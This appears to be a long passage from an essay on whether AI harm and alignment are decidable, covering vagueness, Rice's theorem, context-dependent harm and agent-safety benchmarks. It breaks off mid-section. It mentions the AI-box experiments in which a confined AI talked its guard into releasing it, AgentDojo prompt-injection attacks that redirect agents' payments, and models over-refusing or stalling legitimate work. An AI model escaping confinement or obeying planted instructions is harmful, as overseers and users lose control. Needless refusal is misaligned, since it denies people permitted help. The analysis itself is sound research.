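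According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, supervaluationists have to give up reductio ad absurdum, the rule that lets one reject an assumption because it leads to a contradiction, once the language contains a word such as "definitely". "Clear case" looks like such a term. The 2021 proof uses reductio. The proof about separators does not, because it takes any candidate S and constructs a pair that S gets wrong. It also contains no vague words, since it is only about programs and digits. We bring in harm only afterwards, by attaching an act to each digit.

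Degree theorists hold that "this is a harm" can be partly true, on a scale from 0 (fully false) to 1 (fully true). They could ask for a checker that returns the degree to which a run is harmful. Since the chlorine has degree 1 and the 7 has degree 0, rounding the answers of a checker whose error was always below one half would give a separator. So no checker can estimate the degree even that roughly for every program. A checker that may be off by exactly one half can always answer 0.5, which tells us nothing about the run. Computer scientists study many approximation tasks as "gap problems" of this form, and Goldreich's *On Promise Problems* lists them among the main uses of promise problems.

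All three theories support the theorem about TwoActs, but they give different results for a program whose only effect is a borderline case of harm. The program runs T on I and, if T stops, causes forty minutes of queasiness. Suppose an endless run does no harm. On sharpenings that count the queasiness as a harm, the program does harm exactly when T stops, so no checker is right about every run. On the other sharpenings, the program never does harm, so a checker that always answers "harmless" is right about every run.

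For a supervaluationist, then, the claim that harm by this program is undecidable is neither true nor false. An epistemicist will say that it is one or the other, but that we cannot know which. If a degree theorist gives the queasiness degree 0.5, a checker that may be off by a quarter can always answer 0.25, but a checker whose error is always less than a quarter would solve the halting problem. The case is trivial as a promise problem, because no run is clearly harmful and "harmless" is always an acceptable answer. The theorem about clear cases gives no information about programs like this one.

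### Is "clear case" itself vague?

The promise relies on a division between clear cases and the rest, and that division looks vague too. Nobody can name the second at which queasiness stops being clearly harmless. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* (Wright 2010) quotes Michael Dummett's example of hills and mountains. If we introduce the word "eminence" for whatever is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain, some things will still be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences, and a further word for those would have the same problem. If "clear case" has no definite extent, a critic can object that the promise problem is no better defined than the original one.

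Wright denies that there is any such hierarchy. He thinks the idea of one comes from picturing borderline cases as a third category between two others, with edges of its own. He also doubts that the behavior of a word like "definitely" could explain vagueness, because a language without that word would be just as vague. Diana Raffman reports that a minority of ordinary speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which is some evidence that calling a case borderline is always optional.

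Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid saying "borderline borderline" only because it is confusing, and that "borderline" generates a sorites argument just as "heap" does. They seem to be right at least that "clear case" has no sharp boundary, since it is hard to believe that one particular second is the last clearly harmless one.

The proof doesn't need that edge, because we can replace the promise "the outcome is a clear case" with "T stops on I with output 0 or 1", which is exact. The proof then relies on only two claims about harm, that releasing chlorine into a crowded hall is harmful and that showing a 7 on an unused screen is not. A checker that is right about all clear cases is right about these two acts, wherever the clear cases end. A critic who objects that "clear" is vague would have to doubt one of the two verdicts, and the vagueness gives no reason to do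 so.

Some definitions of harm also leave cases undecided but draw an exact line around them. In an example Wright takes from John Foster, a certain composition and appearance are necessary for being a pearl, and having them and forming naturally in an oyster is sufficient. Artificial pearls then fall in between, but no object is on the border between a pearl and an artificial pearl. Wright doesn't think that words like "red" work this way, but a written policy might. A hospital could rule that a medication error is harmful if the patient needs an extra night in a ward, and harmless if nobody records a symptom. Neither rule covers a patient who is sick for an hour and goes home. The records show which patients are in this group, so the clear cases form an exact set and the objection doesn't apply.

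### Texts that are already finished

Every proof so far is about what a program will do. Once the program has run and produced a text, the only question is whether the text is harmful. For texts of limited length, a program can look up the verdicts in a finite table, as with the judge of short texts. The table is still finite if each entry includes a short description of the reader and the purpose.

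Vagueness adds candidate tables, but each one is still finite. If three of the texts are borderline, there are at most eight ways to complete the table, and penumbral connections may rule some of them out. Every sharpening is one of these tables and is therefore computable. An epistemicist thinks that one table is correct and that nobody can know which. A supervaluationist accepts that some table is correct but denies that it is true of any particular table that it is the correct one. A degree theorist can fill the table with numbers, rounded to two decimal places. They disagree about what a correct table would be, and computability theory has no bearing on that.

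Programs of limited length also have finite tables. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about busy beavers, which are machines that write the most symbols possible for their size before stopping. For each size, some algorithm recognizes the busy beavers, but no single algorithm does so for every size. The algorithms must become more complex without limit as the size increases.

Filling in a missing table entry for a program requires finding out what the program will do, and no single method works for every program. When the entry is for a finished text with a stated reader and purpose, people may know all the relevant facts and still have to decide whether the text counts as "harmful".

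Software that filters text has to decide borderline cases. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, explains that a trained classifier typically gives each item a probability of belonging to a category, and that somebody chooses the threshold that turns this probability into a yes or no. A filter that gives the painkiller's dosage table a score of 0.6 for harm will block it if the threshold is 0.5 and let it through if the threshold is 0.7. A computer can apply either threshold. Égré notes that the choice between them depends partly on utility, which here means weighing the harm of preventing a nurse from checking a prescription against the harm of helping a poisoner choose a dose.

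## Fox's objection that morality may depend on how a program works

The proofs discussed so far each concern a specific harmful act, such as releasing chlorine. Several recent papers instead use Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can decide whether an AI system is "aligned" or "safe", without specifying a harmful act. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) objects that this theorem covers only properties determined by a program's outputs. He argues that whether a machine is moral may also depend on how it produces those outputs.

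### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Printing 7 when given 3 is a semantic property, but being under 100 lines long is not, because anyone can lengthen a program without changing its outputs. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. Rice's theorem is that every nontrivial semantic property is undecidable.

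The proof uses the same construction as Pérez-Acle's proof about rules for visible behavior. Let Idle be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose Idle lacks the property and some program G has it. Let X be a program that silently runs T on I and then behaves like G. X gives the same outputs as G if T stops and the same as Idle if T runs forever, so deciding whether X has the property also decides whether T stops. If Idle has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

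X and G are different texts, and the argument carries the property from one to the other only because the property is semantic. The split into two cases also assumes that Idle either has the property or lacks it. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) identifies this as one of the places where the usual proof relies on the law of excluded middle, and gives a proof that adds no such reasoning. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a shorter proof that resembles Strachey's trick. In it, a program runs the supposed checker on its own text, then behaves like a program without the property if the answer is yes and like one with the property if the answer is no.

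In both versions of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, omitting the word "semantic", which makes the statement false. Having exactly ten internal states, for example, is a nontrivial property that anyone can check by counting. The error doesn't affect their theorem about harm, which they derive directly from the halting problem. They use Rice's theorem for a separate claim, that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

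Their own example of the busy beaver falls outside Rice's theorem. If someone adds an unused state to a busy beaver, its output stays the same, but the enlarged machine no longer writes the most symbols possible for its size. Being a busy beaver is therefore not a semantic property, although it is still undecidable.

### Proofs that leave "aligned" undefined

Rice's theorem holds for every nontrivial semantic property, so an author can use it to prove that alignment is undecidable without settling what alignment is. Suppose several people define "safe" differently because they disagree about harm, for example about whether a program that prints the dosage table is safe. If each definition is nontrivial and depends only on a program's outputs, no algorithm can correctly check every program against any of them. But authors who use the theorem this way still have to assume that "safe" is a yes-or-no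 property of what a program outputs, and they make this assumption in different ways.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) define alignment using a judge function, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns True if the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. They assume that somebody has already written the judge, and that it rejects at least one output and, for every input, accepts at least one. They show that no verifier can decide for every AI whether it is aligned. One of their arguments is a version of Strachey's trick.

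The judge never has to assess an endless run, because such a run produces no output. The proof treats a model that never answers as misaligned, though one could just as well call it aligned because the judge has rejected nothing. Either choice leads to undecidability, as with the two cases for Idle.

Melo and colleagues mostly want to avoid the result. If a model always stops, engineers can run the judge on each output and replace whatever it rejects with a stock reply that it accepts. The combined system is aligned by construction. The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is then to define the judge, and that definition has to settle all the questions about harm.

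The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), repeats the claim that alignment becomes decidable once a system is sure to stop. The claim is true if the number of possible inputs is finite, as in the paper's example of a network that reads L bits and so has 2^L inputs to check. It is false if inputs can be any length. Let Delayed(T, I) be a program that takes a text of n characters and runs T on I for n steps. If T has stopped by then, Delayed releases chlorine into the crowded hall. Otherwise it shows a 7 on the unused screen. Delayed always stops, but it is harmless on every input exactly when T never stops on I, so no procedure can decide which programs of this kind are safe.

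Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, replaces the judge with an alignment objective, which gives each system a score from 0 to 1. A system is aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. The objective must be mathematically defined but need not be computable, so it could express a much richer idea of harm than a judge that is itself a program. Agarwal concludes from Rice's theorem that alignment is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. For feedforward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers, Agarwal concludes that verification is possible but NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Agarwal places today's language models in the second group because they have limited context and numerical precision.

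Agarwal says that alignment is semantic by definition, but the definition cited only explains what "semantic" means. The definition of the objective allows systems to be scored in any way, including ways that depend on how they work. So the claim that alignment is semantic is an extra assumption, which Fox disputes.

Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot tell an aligned system from a misaligned one that differs only on inputs it hasn't tried. This argument assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by testing it. In Agarwal's toy example, a single number θ determines each system, which is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that could read θ would answer at once, so in this example, at least, inspecting the system is easier than testing its behavior.

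*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an alignment property as a set of functions. Two programs that compute the same function are therefore both aligned or both misaligned, and Rice's theorem applies immediately. The paper defends this choice only by remarking that safety is about what a system does, "not about its source code".

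The same paper extends the result to systems that rewrite themselves, proving that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will keep its status as safe or unsafe after its next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status, so this property must be semantic too. Gumbau Mezquita therefore assumes that the result of a modification depends only on the function the program computes, not on how the program is written. This assumption is much harder to accept here than it was for harm, because programs that edit their own code don't generally behave that way. The same edit can have different effects on two differently written programs that give the same outputs.

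### Traits of machines

Fox distinguishes properties of functions from traits of machines. A function here is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. Many machines can compute the same function, just as there are many ways to calculate the Fibonacci numbers. A trait is any collection of machines. Fox calls a trait semantic if, whenever it includes one machine, it includes every other machine that computes the same function, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem carries over to semantic traits, so every nontrivial one is undecidable. The theorem does not apply to syntactic traits, some of which, such as having n states, are easy to decide.

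Any nontrivial trait that requires a machine to finish within some number of steps is syntactic, even if the limit depends on the length of the input. Adding enough useless loops to a machine with the trait makes it exceed the limit, so it loses the trait while still computing the same function.

Fox conjectures that intelligence has such a limit. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers. The conjecture is a good reply to the claim that nobody could recognize a superintelligent machine, because Alfonseca and colleagues support that claim only with Rice's theorem.

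Fox accepts that a syntactic trait can be undecidable, such as having n states and halting on every input. The proof has a gap, because it moves from a separate procedure for each n to a single procedure for every n. If the machines use a fixed set of symbols, only finitely many have n states, so for each n a finite table can list the ones that always halt. The example works if the trait is changed to having an even number of states and halting on every input. Adding one unused state removes this trait without changing any output, so the trait is syntactic. A procedure that decided it could also determine whether any given machine always halts, after adding an unused state if its number of states is odd, and Rice's theorem rules that out.

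The paper also gives a general test for undecidability. Two machines are equivalent if they compute the same function. A trait is undecidable if some machines share it with all their equivalents, and a finite, nonzero number of machines have it but have an equivalent that lacks it. Fox suggests that someone might use this test to show that morality is undecidable. But the test cannot succeed in the case Fox thinks most likely, where a machine must act within a time limit to be moral. Every moral machine then has equivalents that are too slow to be moral, so no machine meets the first condition.

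### Contained machines and moral machines

Fox applies this scheme to two traits that people might want in an AI. One is containment, which requires that a machine not leak classified information (information whose spread could harm humanity), either in its outputs or while computing them. Fox reads Alfonseca and colleagues as imposing only the condition on outputs, and agrees that containment is then semantic and undecidable. Adding the condition on the computation makes containment syntactic, because a machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then do exactly what some contained machine does. The two machines give the same outputs, but anyone watching the first one's tape learns the secret.

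Similarly, a moral machine must produce outputs that lead to morally responsible actions and compute them in a morally responsible way, for example without using a ruinous amount of energy. Fox doesn't claim that this is the right definition. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben on how unclear it would be to reduce moral responsibility to minimizing harm, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Leben asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property, and how likely a harm must be before it counts. Any action could lead to harm, so a robot without such a threshold couldn't do anything.

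Leben's questions give the objection little support because they are about which actions count as harmful, and someone could answer them in many ways without considering how a program works. If one person sets the threshold for likely harm at 1% and another at 10%, they define two sets of acceptable outputs, and Rice's theorem applies to both as long as neither is trivial. Fox leaves the questions open, along with the worry that no machine would be moral by everyone's standards, and relies on the two-part structure of the definition.

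Fox argues for a time limit on morality mainly through an example. An autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose among three paths. It can go straight over a 400-meter cliff, stop by hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, or stop by hitting a car full of elderly people head-on at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If the program has not chosen in time, the bus goes over the cliff. Fox grants that nobody would call a human driver immoral for one slow decision, but argues that a machine that deliberates too long in almost every serious case should not count as moral. Fox therefore conjectures that moral machines have a time limit.

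The slow program is wrong, though, because the children die, so someone who judges only by outcomes would condemn it too. It causes trouble for Rice's theorem because the function that a Turing machine computes records the machine's output but not when the output arrives. A record of what the bus does at every moment would distinguish the slow program from a fast one, without any reference to the code. The example shows that the usual mathematical notion of output omits something that matters morally, but it gives no reason to think that people must look inside a machine to judge it. The example of the erased secret comes closer to giving such a reason, but even there the harm comes from what an observer learns.

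### Whether the halting argument survives

Fox shows that Rice's theorem may not apply to morality, and concludes that morality may be decidable. Whether it is depends on what one can prove without Rice's theorem.

The 2021 theorem about harm still holds, because its proof doesn't involve comparing programs with the same outputs and so doesn't need the semantic condition. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops. The harmful act can be any event that a programmer can place after T, even one that leaves no trace in the output. For example, a machine could run T without revealing anything, then write a secret on its tape and erase it. The secret leaks exactly when T stops, so containment is undecidable even with Fox's second condition.

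Fox also expects containment to be undecidable, but for what the paper calls experimental reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five experiments and, using only a chat interface, persuaded the person guarding it to let it out in three of them. These experiments are evidence that confinement can fail, but they have little bearing on whether a procedure could determine which machines will escape.

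A time limit is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a moral machine must always answer within the limit and never do harm. Then HaltHarm is never moral, because it does harm if T stops and misses the limit if T runs forever. A checker can therefore answer "not moral" every time without knowing anything about T. TwoActs had the same problem when long runs were harmful because of the electricity they used.

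Delayed avoids this problem. It does about n steps of work on an input of n characters, so it stays within any time limit that grows sufficiently fast with the length of the input, and it is harmless on every input exactly when T never stops. Whether a program is always prompt and never harmful is therefore undecidable, even though this is a syntactic trait. *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a similar program for conversation. It simulates T and prints a harmless sentence about each step, and if T stops, it prints a sentence advocating violence. Because it prints sentences throughout, nobody could object that it is slow.

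In Fox's own example of the bus, however, the time limit does make morality decidable, because the deadline is fixed and the sensors can deliver only finitely many readings. A checker could simulate the program on each possible reading for one second's worth of steps, then look up the resulting action in a table of acceptable actions. This would take far too long in practice, but it would always give the right answer, provided that people had agreed on the table.

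When inputs can be of any length, even whether a machine keeps to a time limit can be undecidable. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) proves this for machines with a single tape. If the limit grows more slowly than n log n, where n is the length of the input, a procedure can decide whether a machine always keeps to it. For a limit like 100n + 1, checking the machine on sufficiently short inputs is enough, according to *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (2013). If the limit grows at least as fast as n log n, no procedure works for every machine. Nor can any procedure tell in general whether a machine runs in polynomial time, a common standard for being reasonably fast.

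Other versions of Rice's theorem take account of speed. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (2008) considers sets of programs that include, along with each program, every other program with the same outputs and similar complexity, meaning roughly that their running times grow at similar rates. Under weak assumptions, the only decidable sets of this kind are trivial. In *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, Moyen and Simonsen (2019) prove a generalization that applies to both running time and memory use.

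These results count against Fox's conclusion that no version of Rice's theorem can show that it is undecidable whether a machine is one people want. The 2008 theorem applies if people care about a program's outputs and roughly how its running time grows. It doesn't apply if they care about an exact deadline, because a program that answers in half a second and one that takes two seconds may have similar complexity, even though only the first answers in time to save the bus.

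### Judging outcomes and judging processes

Some people think morality depends on more than outcomes. Suppose two programs answer every request with the same dosage table. One looks the table up, while the other searches for the reply most likely to get someone killed and always happens to end at the table. A person who judges only by outcomes has no reason to prefer either program, but a person who cares about intentions may condemn the second, or its programmer if only people can have intentions. Rice's theorem covers only the outcome-based standard, which classifies the functions that programs compute, as Gumbau Mezquita does. The intention-based standard classifies machines or their makers.

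The second person's standard can still be undecidable. If the objectionable process happens during a run, a programmer can place it after T. For example, a program could print the table, run T, and begin the search for a deadly reply only if T stops. The journal version of the paper by Melo and colleagues gives a related example, whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state, but wrongly lists it as a semantic property. Two networks can give the same outputs through different internal states. The question is still undecidable for programs in general, by the direct argument from halting.

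By contrast, anyone can check a rule about a program's text by reading the program. One such rule rejects any program that contains the instruction to open a chlorine valve. Gumbau Mezquita sets such structural properties aside as irrelevant to safety, but an engineer can make good use of this rule for programs that cannot run other code. Like any cautious check, it also rejects some harmless programs, in this case those that contain the instruction but never execute it.

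Someone who thinks it wrong to include such an instruction, even if the valve never opens, can check a program by reading its code. But no method can determine for every program whether the valve will open, so someone who objects only to that outcome has no general way to check.

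## The same action harmful for one person and harmless for another

Two companies use the same AI agent, and at each company the agent forwards an email to the same outside address. One company's accountants use that address, so its agent has done its job. The other company has never dealt with anyone there, so its agent has leaked confidential information. Both agents have the same code and output, so inspecting the programs would not show which one did harm.

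Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, start from an example like this. They define an agent's owner as whoever deploys it, gives it access to resources and answers for what it does. An action harms the owner if it leaves the owner worse off than before, by the owner's own measure of value. Whether the email does so depends on whom the owner trusts. In other cases, harm depends on what the owner possesses or which actions the owner has authorized. Their proposition is that any classifier given only an action's content, and none of these facts about the owner, will miss some harm.

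A proof takes two lines:

1. A classifier that sees only the email gives the same answer for both companies.
2. If the answer is "harmless", it is wrong about the company with the leak, and if it is "harmful", it is wrong about the company with the accountants.

This proves less than the proposition claims, because the mistake the classifier must make may be a false alarm. A classifier that always answers "harmful" never misses a harm, although an agent that needed its approval could do nothing. The proof also doesn't show how often mistakes happen. If 99 companies in 100 have no business with that address, a classifier that blocks the email is wrong about only one of them.

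The argument uses no computability theory. The classifier lacks a fact, and unlimited computing power would not supply it.

### The Owner-Harm experiments

Zhang and Jiang built a filter called Nous, which combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment, and ran it on two existing tests. AgentHarm contains requests for help with crimes such as fraud and harassment, and harmless requests for comparison. Nous caught all 176 harmful scenarios and blocked none of the 176 harmless ones. In AgentDojo, planted text tries to make an agent act against its user, for example by sending the user's money to a stranger. Nous caught 4 of the 27 attacks.

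A control experiment suggests that something other than the proposition explains this large gap. A general-purpose language model that knew nothing about the owner caught 62.7% of the AgentHarm scenarios and 16 of the 27 AgentDojo attacks (59.3%). Zhang and Jiang conclude that Nous did badly mainly because its rules came from AgentHarm, where agents run scripts and read files, and didn't cover tools for sending money or email. So the gap is not evidence that detecting these attacks requires knowledge of the owner. The control experiment doesn't show that such knowledge is unnecessary, though, because on AgentDojo the language model read a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's planned action, which may have revealed the attack.

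They also varied the context in a pilot with 12 AgentDojo attacks. Telling Nous what the user wanted lowered its detection rate from 14.8% to 8.3%, although they had predicted a rise. Removing the task description from the language model's prompt lowered the model's detection rate from 59.3% to 8.3%. Both results are weak evidence, because 8.3% of 12 attacks is a single attack.

The most relevant evidence comes from running Nous in a working system for eleven days alongside an older filter. Among 30,204 actions, Nous flagged 157 that the older filter had allowed. In most of these, an agent read something and then sent it to a recipient outside the owner's trusted circle. Nous also wrongly blocked four actions, all sent to legitimate internal addresses. The older filter's misses and Nous's wrong blocks both depended on who the recipient was. However, the developer reviewed only a sample of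 the 157 and already knew Nous's decisions.

### Context as part of the input

The same two-line argument applies beyond email. Let H(x, k) be true if output x is harmful in context k. If some x is harmful in one context and harmless in another, no function of x alone can agree with H everywhere. For example, *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) classes "I think so" as safe by itself and unsafe as a reply to a racist claim. The relevant facts can also be far outside the text. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) counts as context the surrounding text, the application in which a model runs, and the culture, geography and history of the people using it.

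The argument still works if x is the entire text of a program. Fox objected that a program's outputs may not determine whether it is moral. In the case of the two companies, even the program's outputs and inner workings together don't determine whether it is harmful, so harm is not a property of the program.

Giving the checker the context as a third input, along with the program and the program's own input, makes the harm predicate H well defined again. The two companies are then different cases, so H can be true of one and false of the other without contradiction.

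The 2021 proof also applies here. SendLater(T, I) is HaltHarm with its second instruction changed to forward the client list to the outside address. At the company that has no business with that address, SendLater does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a checker that was right about every program in every context would solve the halting problem.

For the company with the accountants, SendLater never does harm, and a checker that always answers "harmless" is right about every T and I. So whether programs in this family do harm is undecidable for one owner and trivial to decide for another. This doesn't protect the second owner in general, because there are also people it would not want to see the client list, and we can put one of their addresses in the second instruction. The theorem fails only in a context where nothing the agent could do is harmful, or where everything it could do is.

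The proof needs k to describe only the situation before the program runs. If k included every fact that bears on harm, it would include whether the email will go out. A checker could then read the answer from k, but nobody could fill in that part of k without first finding out whether T stops.

A description of that kind may leave H without a definite value. Suppose a pharmacy's program prints a painkiller's dosage table for a customer who has not yet decided what to do with it. The facts at that moment are compatible both with the customer being a careful parent and with a poisoning next week. In the email case, the owner can avoid this problem by treating the sending itself as the breach, whatever the stranger does afterwards. Treating the printing of the table the same way would mean calling either every copy harmful or none.

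### How much context changes the verdict

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge the same request in different contexts. The researchers paired each of 450 problematic requests, drawn from 45 categories, with one context that should make it safe to answer and another that should make it unsafe. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a large and statistically significant effect on their judgments (p < 0.0001). Because the researchers chose contexts that pull in opposite directions, the experiment shows that people respond to context when someone points it out, but it doesn't measure how often context matters in ordinary use.

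Models mostly agreed with the human majority. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, agreement ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in the safe contexts, where commercial models were more restrictive than people.

Context did not matter in every category. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reuses the CASE-Bench data but leaves out four of the 45 categories. In one of these, crimes involving children, annotators labeled every request "unsafe" in both contexts. In the other three, including the promotion of social stereotypes, context made little difference to people's judgments.

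The context in CASE-Bench mostly concerns what a request is for, but who acts on the reply can matter just as much. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "How can I get in shape for a big event?" Advice to eat smaller portions and exercise more suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but is dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

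Researchers collected replies to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. For some ratings, this judge also received a profile of the user, written by someone with professional experience in the field. Without a profile, the replies to health questions averaged about 5. For the most vulnerable users, the same replies averaged about 3, which the scale describes as "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable users, the scores stayed level or rose slightly, and on financial questions they rose by more than half a point. A single score for everyone therefore overstated how safe the replies were for some users and understated it for others.

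Part of the drop may come from the wording of the judge's instructions. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the prompt, which instructs the judge to consider the user's "vulnerabilities" before ruling out an extreme score. The researchers did not check the ratings against experts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) compared twelve versions of a judge's instructions on replies from six models and found that the wording alone changed the share of replies judged harmful by up to 24.2 percentage points. But it is hard to see how wording that exaggerates danger would also raise the scores of the least vulnerable users.

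Invented profiles can't show how often this happens in real life. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. A model rated ChatGPT's replies first in isolation and then with a profile drawn from the same user's earlier conversations. In isolation, 21% to 26% of conversations were rated high-risk, depending on the country. Adding the profiles raised this by 13 to 17 percentage points.

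About one in four conversations that looked safe in isolation were rated unsafe for the person asking. These were almost 20% of all conversations, which is more than the net rise, so the profiles seem to have also made a few risky-looking conversations safe. Conversations about fitness changed the most, from among the safest to among the riskiest. These ratings are a model's estimates of risk, and nobody checked who came to harm.

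A doctor who thinks the diet advice is fine for the runner and dangerous for the teenager is applying one standard, that advice should not make people ill, to two sets of facts. The runner and the teenager could agree with the doctor about both cases. Adding the user to k is enough here, but it would not help if the three of them disagreed about what counts as a harm. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, a related benchmark, instead treats cases like these as differences in safety standards, which it argues may vary with the user's profile.

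### Missing, false and endless context

A checker with a third input is useful only if someone can supply that input. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests this with AI agents in simulated companies. In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The supervisor's standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's files lowers it to 50,000. The request is forbidden in the version of the task where the notice is already in force, and permitted in the version where it takes effect later.

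A controlled study of 28 such tasks with six models kept the request, the requester and the tools the same, and changed only the fact that determined whether the action was permitted and the records that depended on that fact. The agents completed 89.5% of the tasks when the action was permitted, and took the action in only 3.8% of cases when it was forbidden. So agents that can look up the relevant context usually act on it.

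Zhao and Lin then removed the deciding records from 27 of the tasks, so that the permitted and forbidden versions looked identical to the agent. This is the situation in the two-line proof. As the proof implies, the agents took the restricted action about equally often in both versions (the rates differed by 0.8 percentage points). Overall they took it in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the records showed that they had no permission. Stopping was the safe choice, but in the permitted version it left legitimate work undone.

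That increase came mostly from four privacy tasks, which account for 61 of the 100 runs in which an agent acted without evidence. In the other 23 tasks, the difference was 1.8 points, which could be chance. Three of the four privacy tasks depended on a complete running total of cross-border data transfers, and the fourth on the consent of each person concerned. In the worst case, agents went ahead in 26 of the 36 runs that lacked the deciding record, but in only 2 of the 18 runs where the records ruled out going ahead. A few reassuring records are not enough for tasks like these, because an agent has to know that it has seen every transfer, and a transfer missing from the files looks the same as one that never happened.

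Personal context is open-ended in a similar way. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added to each question up to five facts about the user, drawn from a profile of fourteen. For the most vulnerable users, this raised the average rating of the replies from about 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below what a judge without the profile would give. It seems unlikely that users would mention the wrong facts, because the five they said they would include were almost the same as the five that professionals ranked as most relevant. The remaining gap therefore suggests either that five facts are too few or that the models made poor use of them.

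Context can also be false. If someone falsely tells a chatbot that they are a nurse, a checker may correctly work out H for a nurse, but the answer doesn't apply to the actual user. CASE-Bench does not test for this, since it presents each context as a fact. A company can check a claim against its staff records, as the agents in Zhao and Lin's tests could, but there is usually no such record for an anonymous chatbot user.

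*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, records a consensus that safety depends on context. For example, it says a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Engineers would like to write the relevant context into a specification, but the report lists defining context-dependent safety requirements that a computer can analyze as an unsolved research problem.

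### Whether safety can be a property of a model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is on a web page that isn't included in the model's input. A model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Homework raises the same problem, because a model has no information about whether an essay question comes from a student who is supposed to answer it alone.

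They conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, in tools such as email scanners, which can examine the link. This would bring AI closer to older branches of engineering. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, while researchers typically study large language models apart from any application.

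Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that the model lacks context was truer of the chatbots of 2024 than of an agent that can read a company's records. Zhao and Lin's agents looked up the context they needed and mostly acted on it. But the premise still holds wherever the person giving the instructions also controls what the model can see.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of its deployment. Someone could accept this claim about where to intervene and still agree that harm depends on context. If an output is dangerous in nearly every context, a model that always refuses to produce it will make few mistakes, even without information about the context.

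Narayanan and Kapoor accept two exceptions, sexual images of children and memorized copyrighted text, which they consider problematic however they are used. The CASE-Bench judgments about crimes involving children fit the first exception. The second is less convincing, because a publisher might ask for a passage from its own book. Narayanan and Kapoor also originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject has consented. They still think it reasonable for a model to refuse all nude images, because people lose much less from this than from a refusal to write emails. This argument doesn't require the images to be harmful in every context.

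We can define a property of the program alone by asking about all contexts at once, in one of two ways. The first is to ask whether the program would do harm in at least one context. Almost any output would do harm in some context, even "I think so". If every output qualifies and silence does not, a program has this property exactly when it eventually outputs something. No procedure can decide that for every program, but the property is so broad that even a spelling checker has it.

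Suppose instead that we ask whether a program would do harm in every context. If no output is harmful in every context, no program has this property, and a checker that always answers "no" is right. If at least one output is harmful in every context, we can place it after T, as in HaltHarm, and the question is undecidable again. The chlorine is not such an output, because in some contexts the hall is empty.

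## Young's argument that harm can never be fully specified

In *What is Harm? Baby Don't Hurt Me!* (January 2025), Robin Young of the University of Cambridge argues that every specification of harm is incomplete, however long it is. Young assumes that harm is external, meaning that something other than the specification determines what is harmful. The argument uses information theory, which studies how much one thing reveals about another, rather than limits on computation, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem would face the same limit.

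### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone learns it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. If an outcome is harmful with probability p and otherwise harmless, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

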